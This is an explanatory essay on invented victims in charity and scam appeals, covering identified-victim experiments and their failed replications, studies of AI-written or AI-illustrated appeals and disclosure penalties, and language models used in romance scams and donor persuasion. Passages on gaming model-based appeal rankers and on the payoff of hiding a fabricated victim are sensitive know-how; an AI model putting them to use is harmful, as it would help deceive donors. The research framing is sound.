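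*Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel and colleagues, 2025) tested what AI adds to romance scams. About two dozen participants exchanged messages for a week with human operators and with a language model, without knowing which was which. They reported more trust in the model, and 46% complied with the model's requests, compared with 18% for the human operators. The researchers also interviewed 145 people who had worked inside scam operations and found that language models were already widely used there. The commercial safety filters they tested flagged none of the romance conversations. This is not surprising, since a message asking how someone slept looks harmless before any request for money.

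The experiment involved very few people and lasted only a week, while this kind of scam usually takes months. Agreeing to a researcher's harmless request is also very different from emptying a savings account. The experiment makes it hard to argue that people would quickly notice they were talking to a machine and lose interest, but it doesn't show that a model would have got more than $90,000 from Jean Booth.

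AI may matter more for the labour it saves. Somebody has to write the messages for all 177 Henry Clerks. In *Examining fifty cases of convicted online romance fraud offenders*, a study of people convicted in Nigeria, 74% were university students. Many other scams come from compounds where criminal syndicates put large numbers of people to work at keyboards. If a model can do most of the writing, one operator can keep up many more courtships at once, including with people whose savings were too small to be worth a human's time. There would then be more victims in the statistics, rather than larger losses per victim. Reports to the FTC rose 22% in the first nine months of 2025, in step with losses, but they would also have risen if more people had decided to report.

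## Experiments on whether one identified victim raises more help

Charity Right, Chance Letikva and St. Joseph's Indian School all assumed that donors give more when shown one child than when given a description of a problem. Early experiments suggested this was true, but larger studies and reanalyses since 2016 have found a much smaller effect or none.

### A family already chosen

Schelling's six-year-old was only an illustration. He wrote in the same essay that a particular person's death stirs "anxiety and sentiment, guilt and awe", and that most of this disappears when the death is a statistic. The claim is hard to test because a name or a photograph can also reveal that the victim is young, or a girl, or poor, and donors may be responding to that. When Jenni and Loewenstein compared four possible explanations in 1997, they found strong support for only one, which was that people care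 more when the victims make up a large share of the group at risk. A child trapped in a well, for example, is the only person at risk. They found little support for vividness, which most fundraisers would probably have put first.

Small and Loewenstein (2003), in *Helping a Victim or Helping the Victim*, tested the effect of identifying a victim without telling donors anything personal about them. They gave 76 students $10 each in tokens, then had half of them draw a card that took the tokens away. Each student who kept the tokens could share them with one who had lost theirs, known only by a number. Some drew the number before deciding how much to give, and others drew it just afterwards. Those who drew first gave $3.42 on average, and the others gave $2.12.

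The researchers then tested the same idea on 234 people at Pittsburgh's airport, shopping centres and other public places. They paid each person $5 to fill in a survey and gave them a letter from Habitat for Humanity, a charity that builds houses. The letter briefly described four families, without names. One version said the charity had already chosen which family would get the house, without saying which, and the other said it would choose later. People gave $2.93 on average when the charity had already chosen and $2.33 when it had not.

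If that result holds, a charity can get some of the benefit of an identified victim without showing a face, giving a name or telling a sad story. It only has to choose whom to help before it asks for money, and tell donors it has done so.

### Rokia

The best-known experiment tested an appeal about Rokia, a seven-year-old girl from Mali. Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2006), in *Sympathy and callousness*, paid 159 people at a university in Pennsylvania $5 each for a survey and then gave them a letter from Save the Children. Some saw a picture of Rokia and read that she was desperately poor and might starve, some read figures instead, such as three million hungry children in Malawi, and the rest got both. The average gift was $2.38 for Rokia alone, $1.14 for the figures alone and $1.43 for both, so adding true information about other hungry people cut gifts by about 40%.

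In another of their experiments, some people first read a paragraph explaining that donors react more strongly to individuals than to statistics. Average gifts to Rokia were $1.36 among people who read it and $2.83 among those who didn't. The paragraph hardly changed gifts in response to statistics ($1.26 with it, $1.17 without), so it narrowed the gap mainly by reducing gifts to Rokia.

This research soon led to advice for charities. Knowledge at Wharton, a business school's online magazine, quoted Small as saying that many charities make the mistake of "trying to appeal both to emotion and to reason". To follow that advice, a charity with real programmes has to leave out figures that someone who has invented a child would not have.

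### One child or eight

Kogut and Ritov (2005), in *The "Identified Victim" Effect*, asked whether a group of identified victims would attract as much help as a single one. They told 247 students at the Hebrew University in Jerusalem about either one sick child or eight. The drug needed to save the one child or all eight cost the same total, 1.5 million shekels (about $300,000). Some students received no identifying details, while others received ages, ages and names, or ages, names and a photograph.

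Students said they would give 47 shekels to a single child when they had no details about the child, and 84 when they had the child's age, name and photograph. The increase was statistically significant only when the photograph was included. For a group of eight children, the amount stayed at about 44 shekels with or without these details. In a later experiment, 78 students could give real money. They gave an average of 6.37 shekels to one identified child and 3.22 to the group of eight.

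Their companion paper, *The singularity effect of identified victims in separate and joint evaluations* (2005), again used real money and found a similar gap, with 10.71 shekels given to a single child and 5.03 to a group. When students saw both appeals and had to choose between them, they gave an average of 5.29 shekels to the group, now seven children, and 2.29 to the single child. The preference for the single child reversed once students could compare the two appeals, and a fundraising letter about one child doesn't offer that comparison.

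### Whether these children were real

Rokia was probably a real girl, since Small and colleagues took her picture and description from Save the Children's website. The letter's promise that any money would go to her is more doubtful. The researchers passed the gifts to the charity, and everyone in the experiment had also read that the money would relieve a food crisis in Southern Africa and Ethiopia. Rokia lived in Mali, which is in neither place. Like the child sponsorship schemes that the Fundraising Regulator examined, the letter let donors think they were helping one girl when their money may have gone into a pool.

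The Habitat letters contained a smaller untruth. Small and Loewenstein handed out the two versions at random, but the charity had presumably either chosen a family or not, so one group of readers was misinformed.

The eight sick children were almost certainly invented victims, illustrated with a picture of real children. In the last experiment of the companion paper, Kogut and Ritov used the same group portrait to illustrate eight gifted two-year-olds who qualified for an expensive 16-year study programme. They don't suggest in either paper that either story was true of the children pictured. The researchers gave the money to an Israeli charity that helps children with cancer, so the students' donations funded a cause similar to the one described to them, as happened with Charity Right's donors.

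Inventing the victims does not make these results wrong. People gave real money because they believed in the victim, whether or not the victim existed. But none of these experiments compared a real child with an invented one, or told donors afterwards that the child was invented and let them reconsider.

### How the effect shrank

In 2016 Lee and Feeley pooled 41 effects from 22 experiments and found an average correlation of about .05 between seeing an identified victim and giving more, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The correlation was close to zero in the three largest studies, including .004 in one with 12,802 participants.

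When large studies find no effect and small ones find a strong one, researchers suspect publication bias, the tendency of journals and authors to publish striking results and leave others unpublished. Maier, Wong and Feldman reanalysed the pooled studies using statistical methods that correct for this bias. They found moderate evidence of it, and after correction the average correlation fell to .002. They calculated that the evidence was about 15 times more likely if there was no effect than if there was one.

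FORRT's online atlas of replications lists an attempt to repeat the Rokia experiment as failed. According to its entry *Sympathy and callousness*, this is because identifying the victim explained essentially none of the variation in giving. The atlas also lists the replication of Kogut and Ritov's study as failed. According to FORRT's *The "identified victim" effect*, the only recorded replication, by Majumder and colleagues in 2024, found no difference between a single identified victim and a single unidentified one.

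Majumder and colleagues recruited 2,003 Americans through an online marketplace for small paid tasks and kept 1,835 after exclusions. Participants read about one sick child or eight, and some saw names and photographs. Their answers about money, distress and sympathy barely differed between these versions. The one exception was that participants offered somewhat less when the researchers described the children as Russian and gave them names like Dmitry and Yelena.

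### What an effect of 0.10 means

Psychologists often measure such effects with *d*, the difference between two groups' average gifts divided by the standard deviation, which describes how widely individual gifts are spread. Lee and Feeley's correlation of .05 corresponds to a *d* of about 0.10. If gifts follow a bell curve, the average person who saw the identified victim then gives more than about 54% of the people who saw the other appeal, compared with 50% if there were no effect.

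In the first Rokia experiment, the standard deviation was about $1.90, so a *d* of 0.10 would be a difference of about 19 cents. Small and colleagues found a gap of $1.66 in average donations between the appeal about Rokia and the one that gave figures, a *d* of around 0.9.

People who saw only the figures gave $1.17 on average, so an extra nineteen cents would have raised the total by about 16%, a valuable increase for a charity that sends a million letters. This estimate is rough. Gifts in these experiments did not follow a bell curve, since many people gave nothing or the whole $5, and people who open a charity's letter at home have not just been handed $5. If the corrected correlation of .002 is right, the gain is less than one cent.

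Small samples could have made a small effect look large. An experiment needs about 1,570 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a *d* of 0.10, and the early experiments had roughly 30 to 120. With 50 people in each group, a difference is statistically significant only if the measured *d* is about 0.4 or more, so any significant positive result from a study of that size overstates a true effect of 0.10 at least fourfold.

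The replications cannot rule out an effect as small as Lee and Feeley's estimate. The confidence interval that FORRT quotes for the repeat of the Rokia experiment extends to a *d* of about 0.11, so it barely includes that estimate. Majumder and colleagues had about 460 people on each side of their main comparison, enough to detect a *d* of 0.2 but not to reliably detect one of 0.10. Both studies are strong evidence against the effect as textbooks describe it, but the evidence against a tiny effect comes mostly from the reanalysis.

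### Hypothetical money, online volunteers and changed materials

Defenders of the original findings can say that the replications changed too much. They can object, for instance, that people who only imagine giving may not be moved by a particular child. This objection has some force against the repeat of the Rokia experiment, which used hypothetical money where the original used real dollar bills. It has much less force against Majumder and colleagues, because the experiment they repeated also used hypothetical gifts.

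Evidence from similar participants counts against another objection, that people who answer online surveys for small payments are jaded or do not read carefully. Chan and Feldman (2025), in *Factors impacting effective altruism*, recruited 1,403 Americans from the same kind of online pool and reproduced several known biases in giving, including preferences for charities that seemed to waste less (*d* = 0.70) and for helping one's own group (*d* = 0.52). Majumder and colleagues' participants read closely enough to notice whether a child was Russian.

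A better objection to the replication is that it changed the materials. Kogut and Ritov let students name any sum, but Majumder and colleagues capped answers at $5. The average was about $3, and in one condition more than a third of people chose the maximum, which left little room for an appealing child to raise the figure. The photographs were also slightly distorted. An uncapped replication with real money and several thousand people would do more to resolve the question than further argument. Still, if the effect appears only with one set of photographs, one kind of student and no upper limit, it is not much use to a fundraiser.

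Another kind of experiment tests whether people will choose to save fewer lives when the people saved are identified. *Seven (weak and strong) helping effects systematically tested* (Erlandsson, 2021) reports ten studies with 9,187 participants. Two of the studies were about identified victims, one concerning children with cancer and the other COVID-19. People did not prefer saving fewer identified patients to saving more unidentified ones, although they did prefer saving fewer people now to saving more in the future.

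### The advice that survives

Despite all this, *What Works to Increase Charitable Donations?* (Saeri, Slattery and colleagues, 2026), a review of 21 earlier reviews, lists emphasising individual beneficiaries among the four best-supported ways to raise more money, along with making donations visible, describing their impact and offering tax relief. The paper carries a 2022 copyright and its last search was in March 2021, so it could not have covered either replication.

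The recommendation also rests on a review of a slightly different question. Butts and colleagues examined how help changes as the number of victims grows, using 41 studies of 13,259 people. Larger groups drew less help, with a correlation of −.11, partly because donors felt that their gift would make less difference. This is a reason to write about a single family, or to say what one gift will pay for, but it does not show that the family needs a name and a face. The effect was also weaker for severe and certain disasters such as famine, the subject of many appeals that use a child's face.

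Across the fundraising tactics that Saeri and colleagues could pool, the average correlation with giving was .08, though they doubted that this was the true average. Lee and Feeley's .05 is not far below that, at least before correcting for publication bias.

The main alternative to a moving story is evidence that the charity works. In a 2026 paper in *Nature Communications*, Hornsey, Spence and Chapman pooled studies of giving and perceived effectiveness. People who rated a charity as more effective also gave more, with a correlation of .42. When researchers varied the charity's effectiveness themselves, the correlation fell to .03, with a margin of error that included zero. They conclude that people may think of themselves as effective altruists but "give like empathic ones".

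Although their work did not test identified victims, it suggests caution about one argument for the effect, that donors who feel more distress or sympathy also give more. Kogut and Ritov, among others, found this correlation. But generous people may simply report stronger feelings, just as people who already like a charity may rate it as effective. Their work also means that an honest charity cannot count on good evidence to make up for a dull story.

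### Software that reads appeals

Some organisations now use language models to assess grant applications or advise donors, so an appeal may have to persuade a model before it reaches a person. Raiyan (2026), in *Narrative over Numbers*, ran versions of these experiments on 16 language models and collected 51,955 usable answers over ten experiments. In the basic experiment, the models read about either a child like Rokia or millions of hungry people and chose how much of an imaginary $5 to give. They gave an average of $4.06 to the child and $3.79 to the millions. The pooled *d* was 0.223, about twice Lee and Feeley's figure for people.

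That average conceals enormous differences between models.

| Model | Average gift to one identified victim | Average gift to statistical victims | *d* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | $4.36 | $3.18 | 1.56 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | $4.72 | $3.12 | 1.55 |
| LLaMA 3 70B Instruct | $5.00 | $4.01 | 1.38 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $5.00 | $4.13 | 1.00 |
| Grok 4 | $4.29 | $3.89 | 0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | $5.00 | $5.00 | 0.00 |
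| Claude Opus 4.6 | $2.95 | $3.00 | −0.30 |
| DeepSeek R1 | $2.80 | $3.10 | −0.43 |
| GPT-5.2 | $3.27 | $3.95 | −0.85 |

The lowest-ranked models, including the reasoning model DeepSeek R1, gave more to the statistical victims, though for Claude Opus 4.6 the difference could be due to chance. The version of LLaMA 3 70B trained to follow instructions showed a larger effect than the version without that training (1.38 against 0.47). Raiyan suggests that human raters reward warm responses during this training, so the model learns to favour the touching case.

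Asking models to reason did not reliably reduce the effect. In one experiment it was 0.15 when models simply answered and 0.41 when the prompt asked them to think step by step. It disappeared only when the prompt told them to reason about lives saved per dollar. Explaining the bias to the models did not remove it either, although they could define it correctly 94.5% of the time. They still gave the same amount to the identified child and gave about 18 cents less to the statistical victims. Raiyan compares this to the human result, but it is closer to the opposite, because the people whom Small and colleagues taught about the effect gave less to Rokia.

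It is hard to say what these numbers measure. A model loses nothing by giving away an imaginary $5. Rokia's story is famous among psychologists and has surely appeared in the models' training data. In nine of the ten experiments, the models were told they were taking part in a behavioural economics study, so some may have responded the way they expected a study participant to. The tests ran in March and April 2026, and newer versions may behave differently.

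Even so, the results should worry anyone who lets a model rank appeals. With some models, an applicant who writes a full story about Amara, the invented seven-year-old, could score higher than one who reports how many wells the same money would dig. With others, the story could lower the score. Someone with access to the same model can test dozens of versions and submit the one it scores highest, while an honest charity can write only about children it has met. Partial details may not be enough to raise gifts. When Raiyan added gender, name and location one at a time, gifts fell, and only a full story brought them back up.

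Telling the model to consider cost-effectiveness was the remedy that worked, but an applicant could still commit fraud by inventing the number of people a well will serve instead of inventing a girl. No model in these experiments was asked whether the victim existed, and a fairer ranking still relies on unchecked claims.

### What a fabricator gains

Nearly all of this research compares one person with a group or with statistics. An honest charity with a real programme can usually write about a real person, so it can get any advantage of featuring an individual without inventing one. Fabrication gives an advantage over such a charity only if an invented person draws more help than a real one. These experiments do not measure that difference, but it is probably small as long as donors believe both stories.

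The remaining advantages of inventing a victim are mostly speed, cost and control. A charity can send a letter about an invented earthquake survivor the same afternoon, but it has to find a real survivor, ask permission and perhaps give them some time first. Generating a picture also costs far less than sending a photographer.

Control over the victim's traits may be the most tempting reason to fabricate one, because the experiments suggest which traits draw the most help. In Kogut and Ritov's experiments, it was a single child, shown in a photograph, in mortal danger and from the donors' own society. A fabricator can give an invented victim all of these traits. Chance Letikva's recruiters worked from a similar list, but had to find real families who matched it.

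A charity can get most of these savings honestly. It can ask families for permission before an emergency, keep their stories on file, change names and disclose the change, and choose the next recipient before the letter goes out. Fabricating a victim would then save only a few days and a plane ticket, at the risk of being found out. How donors react to discovering a fabrication is a question for other experiments.

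A scammer has no programme and no children to photograph, so he has to invent a victim to have anyone to collect for. He has little reason to care whether showing a face raises gifts by 16% or not at all.

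## Experiments on AI-made appeals and on telling donors about them

Donors usually give less, or say they would, once they learn that AI made part of an appeal. Several research groups have reported this since 2023, but they told donors different things. In the case of Amara's letter, a charity could disclose that a model wrote the words, that a model made the portrait, or that Amara does not exist. The first two can be true of an appeal for a real child, whose mother may have asked a chatbot for help with the writing or asked the charity not to show her daughter's face. Only the third tells donors that the victim is invented, and researchers have studied it least.

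### Pictures

Arango, Singaraju and Niininen (2023), in *Consumer Responses to AI-Generated Charitable Giving Ads*, showed people charity adverts with children's faces generated by a neural network. In the first of three experiments, people who knew that a face was false, or that AI had made it, said they would give less, felt less empathy and expected to feel less guilt. In the second, people responded better to the charity when it gave an ethical reason for using such images. The researchers measured intentions to give rather than actual gifts.

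New Neuromarketing's *From Pixels to Emotion or Fake it Till You Make It*, a summary for marketers, quotes a note that gave a reason for using an AI image, "AI-generated image. Help us protect children's privacy". Even with that note, people intended to give less than when they saw photographs of real children. The exception was disaster relief, where AI images did about as well as real ones in the third experiment, presumably because people accept that a charity may have no photographs on the first day after an earthquake.

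Baek, Kim and Kim (2024), in *Effect of disclosing AI-generated content on prosocial advertising evaluation*, ran three studies with Americans. In the first, 226 people saw an appeal with an AI-generated picture of a recipient, made with DALL·E 3, and half also saw a notice that AI had generated the advert. Those who saw the notice rated the advert's credibility at 3.56 out of 7, compared with 4.19 for the others. In the second study, with 360 people and an advert for the wildlife charity WWF, the notice reduced credibility less among people who think of AI as humanlike.

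In the third study, 180 people each chose how much of a $2 bonus they would give to WWF if they won it, and the researchers then picked 36 winners at random. People who saw the words "Generated by artificial intelligence" gave $1.20 on average, about 25% less than the $1.61 average among those who saw "Generated by a professional wildlife photographer". However, a gap this large would turn up about one time in 22 even if the labels made no difference.

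Baek and colleagues also used AI to generate the WWF picture that was credited to a photographer. Their study therefore compared an AI label with a false claim of professional work, and the claim may have raised gifts as much as the label lowered them. The paper also reports standard deviations of $1.32 and $1.35, but the largest possible on a scale from $0 to $2 is about $1, so at least one of the printed figures must be wrong. The advert did not show a person in need, so the study is only indirect evidence about children like Amara.

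Zhao, Zhou and Chen tested the label outside the laboratory by running the same appeal and picture on Facebook with and without a note that the image was AI-generated. The note cut clicks by about 25%, according to MarketSmart's *1 Fundraising finding*. Commercial advertisers may face the same reaction. In a field test described in The Decoder's *Telling consumers an ad is AI generated cuts clicks by 31 percent*, adverts with an AI label got about 31.5% fewer clicks than unlabelled adverts made by people. Differences between the adverts themselves could partly explain that gap, whereas the Facebook test changed only the note.

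### Words

Readers who don't know who wrote an appeal seem to like a model's writing at least as much as a person's. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026) showed each participant six short posts for real cancer charities, three written by GPT-4.5 and three by people, without saying who wrote which. Participants could keep a ten-cent bonus or divide it among the charities. In the first experiment, with 658 people, the human writers were 16 students and postgraduates trained in behavioural science. On average, each post by the model received 14.2% of the bonus and each human post received 12.7%.

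In the second experiment, with 642 people, Caffier and colleagues tried to give the human writers a better chance. They recruited 164 ordinary Americans, asked them to write for people like themselves and promised $10 to the writers of the ten most successful posts. The gap widened, with 13.3% for the model and 10.5% for the human writers. Caffier and colleagues did not test professional fundraisers, who may be better at this than ordinary writers.

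The experiments also included posts tailored to the reader's age, sex, politics and religion. Tailoring raised donations in the second experiment but not in the first, and in both, posts tailored to someone else's profile did worse than correctly tailored ones. A fabricator who writes a different letter for each donor therefore needs accurate information about that donor.

Because the bonus was fixed, some of the money given to the model's posts would probably otherwise have gone to the human-written ones. The experiments show that a charity using a model may gain an advantage over a rival that doesn't, but not that donors would give more in total if every charity used one.

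Appeals made with AI tend to lose their advantage when donors learn that AI was used. *AI helps until you say it does*, by Niu, Wang and colleagues, compared fundraising letters written by AI or by people, including some written by one and edited by the other. All of them raised donations by similar amounts when the researchers didn't mention AI. When they disclosed its use, the increase disappeared, even for letters that a person had written and AI had only edited.

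Xu (2024), in *When Transparency Is Costly*, divided 601 people among four versions of an appeal for medical costs, written by a person or by AI, with the authorship disclosed or hidden. The AI's story aroused about as much empathy as the human one when authorship was hidden, but less when it was disclosed. Marquette Today's *How AI can help — and hurt — when people fundraise* (2024), from Xu's university, reports that disclosing AI authorship reduced donations by 22.5%.

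Xu and two colleagues had earlier asked ChatGPT to rewrite more than 900 medical appeals from the crowdfunding site GoFundMe. The new versions were 37% shorter and scored 10.5% higher for emotional language, but 15.4% lower for authenticity on a measure based on the spontaneous and sometimes clumsy features of ordinary writing.

The largest body of evidence comes from real campaigns. Mansouri, Niessen-Ruenzi and Sepehri (2026), in *AI-Generated Fundraising Campaigns*, analysed more than 117,000 GoFundMe campaigns and found that those with the most AI-like text raised more money. This doesn't prove that AI helped, because people who use such tools may also have richer friends or put more work into their campaigns. The researchers therefore ran a preregistered online experiment. AI-written campaigns again drew more donations than human-written ones, but when donors knew about the AI, donations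 fell below those for human-written campaigns. In Niu and colleagues' experiment, disclosure only cancelled the gain from using AI.

By contrast, Xiang and Ye (2025), in *Impact of Introducing an AI Writing Assistant in Charitable Crowdfunding*, found that campaigns on a leading crowdfunding site did worse after it introduced an AI writing tool. They suggest that the tool changed the language of appeals in ways donors did not expect. The two findings may be compatible, since a text can resemble AI writing because its author writes fluently, while a tool offered to everyone may make thousands of appeals sound the same.

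### When the machine does the asking

Fundraisers can also use a model to solicit donations in conversation. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), 2,888 people had a text conversation and then decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to Save the Children. Some talked to Claude Opus 4.6, some talked to one of 18 professional canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years, and a control group chatted about something unrelated. Compared with the control group, people gave an average of 6.6 pence more after talking to a canvasser and 21.3 pence more after talking to the model.

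The researchers had told the model to explain what a gift would achieve, and it outperformed the canvassers without needing a story about a suffering child. This seems at odds with the earlier finding by Hornsey and colleagues that raising a charity's perceived effectiveness hardly affects gifts, but a ten-minute conversation that answers a donor's questions may have more effect than a line in a leaflet. People also rated the model above the canvassers on all the other persuasive techniques the researchers asked about, so the facts may not fully explain its advantage. When the researchers gave people another chance to donate about four and a half months later, they could not detect an effect from either the model or the canvassers.

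Liars could benefit from a related result in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments on political opinions. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and people could hardly tell which claims were false.

Thomas Talhelm of the University of Chicago and colleagues at Renmin University asked whether an AI fundraiser should tell a story differently from a human one. In their first study, according to Chicago Booth's *Who's asking?*, the researchers gave 345 people 100 tokens each and later converted the tokens into real money. The appeal described a seriously ill girl, either in the first person ("I") or in the third ("she"), and came from an AI or a human fundraiser. Participants always knew when AI was involved.

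| Average gift out of 100 tokens | First person | Third person |
|---|---|---|
| AI fundraiser | 69.8 | 44.8 |
| Human fundraiser | 50.2 | 74.7 |

The AI that spoke in the first person did almost as well as the best human appeal, and the difference could be due to chance, although Talhelm had expected people to find a machine saying "I" strange. A second study, of 355 people, replaced the girl with an orphaned student in debt and again found that the AI did better in the first person and human fundraisers did better in the third person. A third study, of 663 people, used a disaster appeal and found the same pattern when the victim was a named individual but not when the appeal described an anonymous group.

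Chicago Booth concludes that openness about AI need not reduce donations. In these studies it often did not, but every participant knew about the AI, so the researchers could not measure what an appeal would have raised if donors had mistaken the AI for a person. Chicago Booth adds that AI messages designed to pass as human did worse, which seems to reflect the messages' style.

The girl in the first study was also fictional. People who gave 70 tokens knew that a machine was making the appeal, but they could not tell from this whether she existed. The United Nations University's avatar Amina also spoke in the first person, but her makers said she was invented.

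### Why donors give less

Researchers have proposed several causes for the penalty. Arango and colleagues, and Xu, found that people feel less empathy for a synthetic face or an AI-written story. Baek and colleagues found that people believe an advert less when AI made it. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, people saw a charity that used AI as less sincere and more interested in hitting financial targets than in helping. *Mitigating the Negative Effect of AI Disclosure on Donation Behavior* (2026), a set of four studies from Jinan University in China, found that people who learned that AI had designed an appeal suspected the charity of trying to manipulate them.

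Talhelm's group found nearly the opposite about manipulation, with participants suspecting human fundraisers of it more than AI ones. *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Fundraisers* (2025), the paper behind the Chicago Booth article, attributes the difference in giving to empathy. The findings may disagree because participants were judging different parties. People may see a machine that asks for money as neutral because it has no obvious use for the money, but they can wonder why a charity chose to use a machine to design its appeal.

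Researchers usually explain why an AI label reduces donations by showing that people who saw the label gave less and also rated the advert lower on, say, credibility, and that the lower ratings statistically account for the lower donations. This leaves room for doubt, because someone who dislikes AI may rate the advert lower on everything. Baek and colleagues also asked people to rate the advert's credibility just before asking for money, which may have made them think harder about the label than a person scrolling past it would.

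Marquette Today quotes Xu as finding it paradoxical that honesty "is costly and that it is punished". This complaint is fair for a mother who used a chatbot to tidy up a true story. Her donors are wrong about very little, yet she may lose a fifth of the money for her child's treatment if she tells them. But if donors give less when they know that a face is invented, their belief that it was real was material in the FTC's sense, and the loss measures how much of the money depended on that belief.

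### Reasons that soften the penalty

Zhao and colleagues found that the penalty disappeared when the charity explained that it used AI "to reduce costs and provide more help for children". The Jinan studies also found that explaining the savings on overheads reduced the penalty, by an amount that depended on the organisation's size. Saving money seems to be a more effective justification than protecting privacy. The privacy explanation helped in Arango and colleagues' experiments, but did not raise gifts to the level for real photographs. However, the experiments on the two reasons used different materials, and nobody has compared the reasons directly.

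Zhao and colleagues also sold a canvas bag for whatever people chose to pay. A note about AI lowered payments when a charity offered the bag, but not when a company offered it and passed the money to a children's charity. People may expect companies, but not charities, to cut corners. Disclosing AI use can still hurt commercial projects, though. Wang and Liang (2026) studied Kickstarter, where people pay in advance for products that don't exist yet, after it required projects to disclose their use of AI. Projects that used AI raised 39.8% less money from 23.9% fewer backers.

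Specific details can also increase trust in AI appeals. In *Can AI-Generated Ads With Future Predictions Drive Higher Donations Than Human-Created Ads?*, Song and Song (2026) found across four studies that people trusted AI-made donation adverts less than human-made ones and intended to give less. Predictions about the future narrowed the gap, and concrete predictions reversed it. *When AI Chatbots Ask for Donations* (2025) found that donation chatbots were less credible than people when they used abstract messages, and that concrete wording restored trust.

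Saying how little the AI did may also help. *The Disclosure Dilemma*, by Long, Oyewole and colleagues, describes research in which people assumed that an "AI-generated" label meant complete automation, and the damage disappeared when they learned that AI had only helped with drafting or clarity. That does not fit well with Niu and colleagues' finding that disclosing AI editing of a letter was enough to cancel the gain. Donors may be stricter than other readers, or the disclosure may have to describe the AI's role in more detail.

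Donors cannot easily check any of these explanations. A fraudster can easily claim to be protecting the children's privacy or keeping costs down, and the experiments measured whether such claims work, not whether they were true. An explanation that reassures donors about an honest charity will probably reassure them about a dishonest one too.

### What nobody told the donors

The table shows which disclosures of AI use researchers compared with saying nothing or with crediting a person. Participants always knew about the AI in Chicago Booth's studies but never knew about it in Caffier and colleagues' studies.

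| Study | AI wrote the text | AI made the picture | The person does not exist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arango and colleagues | No | Yes | In part: the face is false |
| Baek and colleagues | No | Yes | No |
| Zhao and colleagues | Yes | Yes | No |
| Xu | Yes | No | No |
| Niu and colleagues | Yes | No | No |
| Mansouri and colleagues | Yes | No | No |
| Chicago Booth | Always disclosed | No | No |
| Caffier and colleagues | Never disclosed | No | No |

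Arango and colleagues came closest to testing the third admission, but a true story can be illustrated with a fake face. None of these experiments gave people a moving story about one child, told half of them that it had happened to no one, and compared the donations. An experimenter could do this with three versions of one letter, one about a real girl, one about an invented girl presented as real, and one that says the girl is invented. A second request a month later would show whether the disclosure had earned any trust.

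Until somebody runs the experiment, we can only guess how much admitting that a victim is invented would reduce donations. I expect it would reduce them more than admitting that AI helped with the writing, because it concerns the person donors think they are helping. But appeals that describe need in general still raise some money, and a clearly marked example may work the same way.

Even the better-tested penalties may shrink, as the identifiable victim effect did in larger studies. Several independent groups found a penalty with both real and hypothetical money, so a penalty of zero seems unlikely. Its size is much less certain, and figures such as 20% or 25% may change as people get used to AI.

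### Invented victims in the laboratory

Some of these researchers used the practice they were studying. Talhelm's group raised tokens for a girl who did not exist, and Baek and colleagues showed half of their first sample an unlabeled synthetic recipient. Caffier and colleagues attributed fictional posts to real charities. Long and colleagues told some people that AI had made certain health posts, although as far as the researchers knew, it had not.

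Researchers usually justify deceiving participants on the grounds that people who know a victim is invented don't behave like donors, so studying belief in a victim requires making participants believe the victim is real. Ethics committees generally allow this if the harm is small and participants learn the truth afterwards. Caffier and colleagues had ethical approval, told participants at the end that the posts were fictional, and passed the money on to the real charities. They had also told both the human writers and the model to avoid false claims.

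An experiment that invents Amara differs from a charity that does so, even if both send the money to real children. Participants in the experiment have agreed to take part in research, risk ten cents or a small bonus, and learn the truth within the hour. The charity's donors have given no such consent, and the charity hopes they will never find out.

Researchers could also use the explanation at the end to tell participants that the girl was invented and ask whether they wanted to take back their gift. This would take almost no extra effort and would measure the effect of the only admission these experiments left out.

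### What exposure costs

A charity that doesn't disclose its use of AI risks people finding out later. Long and colleagues studied part of this risk in December 2024 by showing 1,500 Americans four health posts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency. Some people saw an AI label from the start, and others were told only after the last post that AI had made the posts.

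Labeling the agency's posts as AI-made at the outset made them less believable, and people remembered 17% less of their content. Telling people afterward did more damage to their trust in the agency and made it seem less open. People who had seen no label did not suspect AI. The agency was not asking for money, and people learned that it had used AI from a neutral sentence in a survey. A donor who reads in a newspaper that a charity made up a starving child would probably be angrier.

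A charity that hides its use of a synthetic victim is betting that donors won't find out. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an honest appeal about a real girl raises 100, while an appeal about a synthetic girl raises 90 if the charity discloses that she is synthetic and 110 if it hides this. If donors find out, the charity keeps the 110 but loses 200 in later gifts.

If the chance of exposure is *p*, hiding that the girl is synthetic brings in 110 − 200*p* on average. This beats the honest appeal's 100 only if *p* is below 5%. The charity can expect 104 at a 3% chance and 90 at a 10% chance, and 90 is no more than if it had told donors the truth.

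The figure of 110 is close to the result of Caffier and colleagues' first experiment, in which model-written posts received about 12% more than human ones. The figure of 90 for disclosure is higher than most of the evidence suggests, which is nearer 75 or 80, but a lower figure would not change the 5% threshold because the charity can always send the honest appeal instead. No experiment supports the figure of 200. The chance of exposure is also unknown, because the published cases include only fabrications that somebody noticed.

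If finding and photographing a real girl costs 15 more than generating one, the appeal with a real girl is worth 85, and openly using a synthetic girl becomes the better of the two honest choices. Hiding that the girl is synthetic is then worth more than disclosing it whenever the chance of exposure is below 10%. The threshold also doubles to 10% in the original example if half of the 200 loss falls on other charities because their donors become suspicious too. A charity that counts only its own losses will therefore take risks that are too high for the sector as a whole.

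A fraudster has no real girl to write about and can raise nothing by admitting that he invented one. Even if exposure cost him the full 200, he would profit from hiding the invention as long as the chance of exposure was below 55%. But he has no later gifts to lose. If exposure costs him only the 10 needed to set up a new page under another name, he clears 100 even when exposure is certain.

Damage to reputation therefore does little to stop him. He loses money if somebody freezes the payments before he can withdraw them, or if exposure leads to a punishment that still applies when he sets up another page. In the example, a platform that catches half of such pages before any money leaves cuts his average takings from 110 to 55. A rule that charities must label AI images reduces gifts to the honest ones, but he loses nothing if he ignores it.

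## Tests of whether people and tools can tell real victims from invented ones

A platform can freeze a fraudster's payments only if somebody works out in time that the victim is invented. Donors can study the picture, and software can look for traces that a generative model left in the file. Both methods catch some fakes but also cast suspicion on real people, and someone raising money for food can't wait long to be cleared.

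### What people can see

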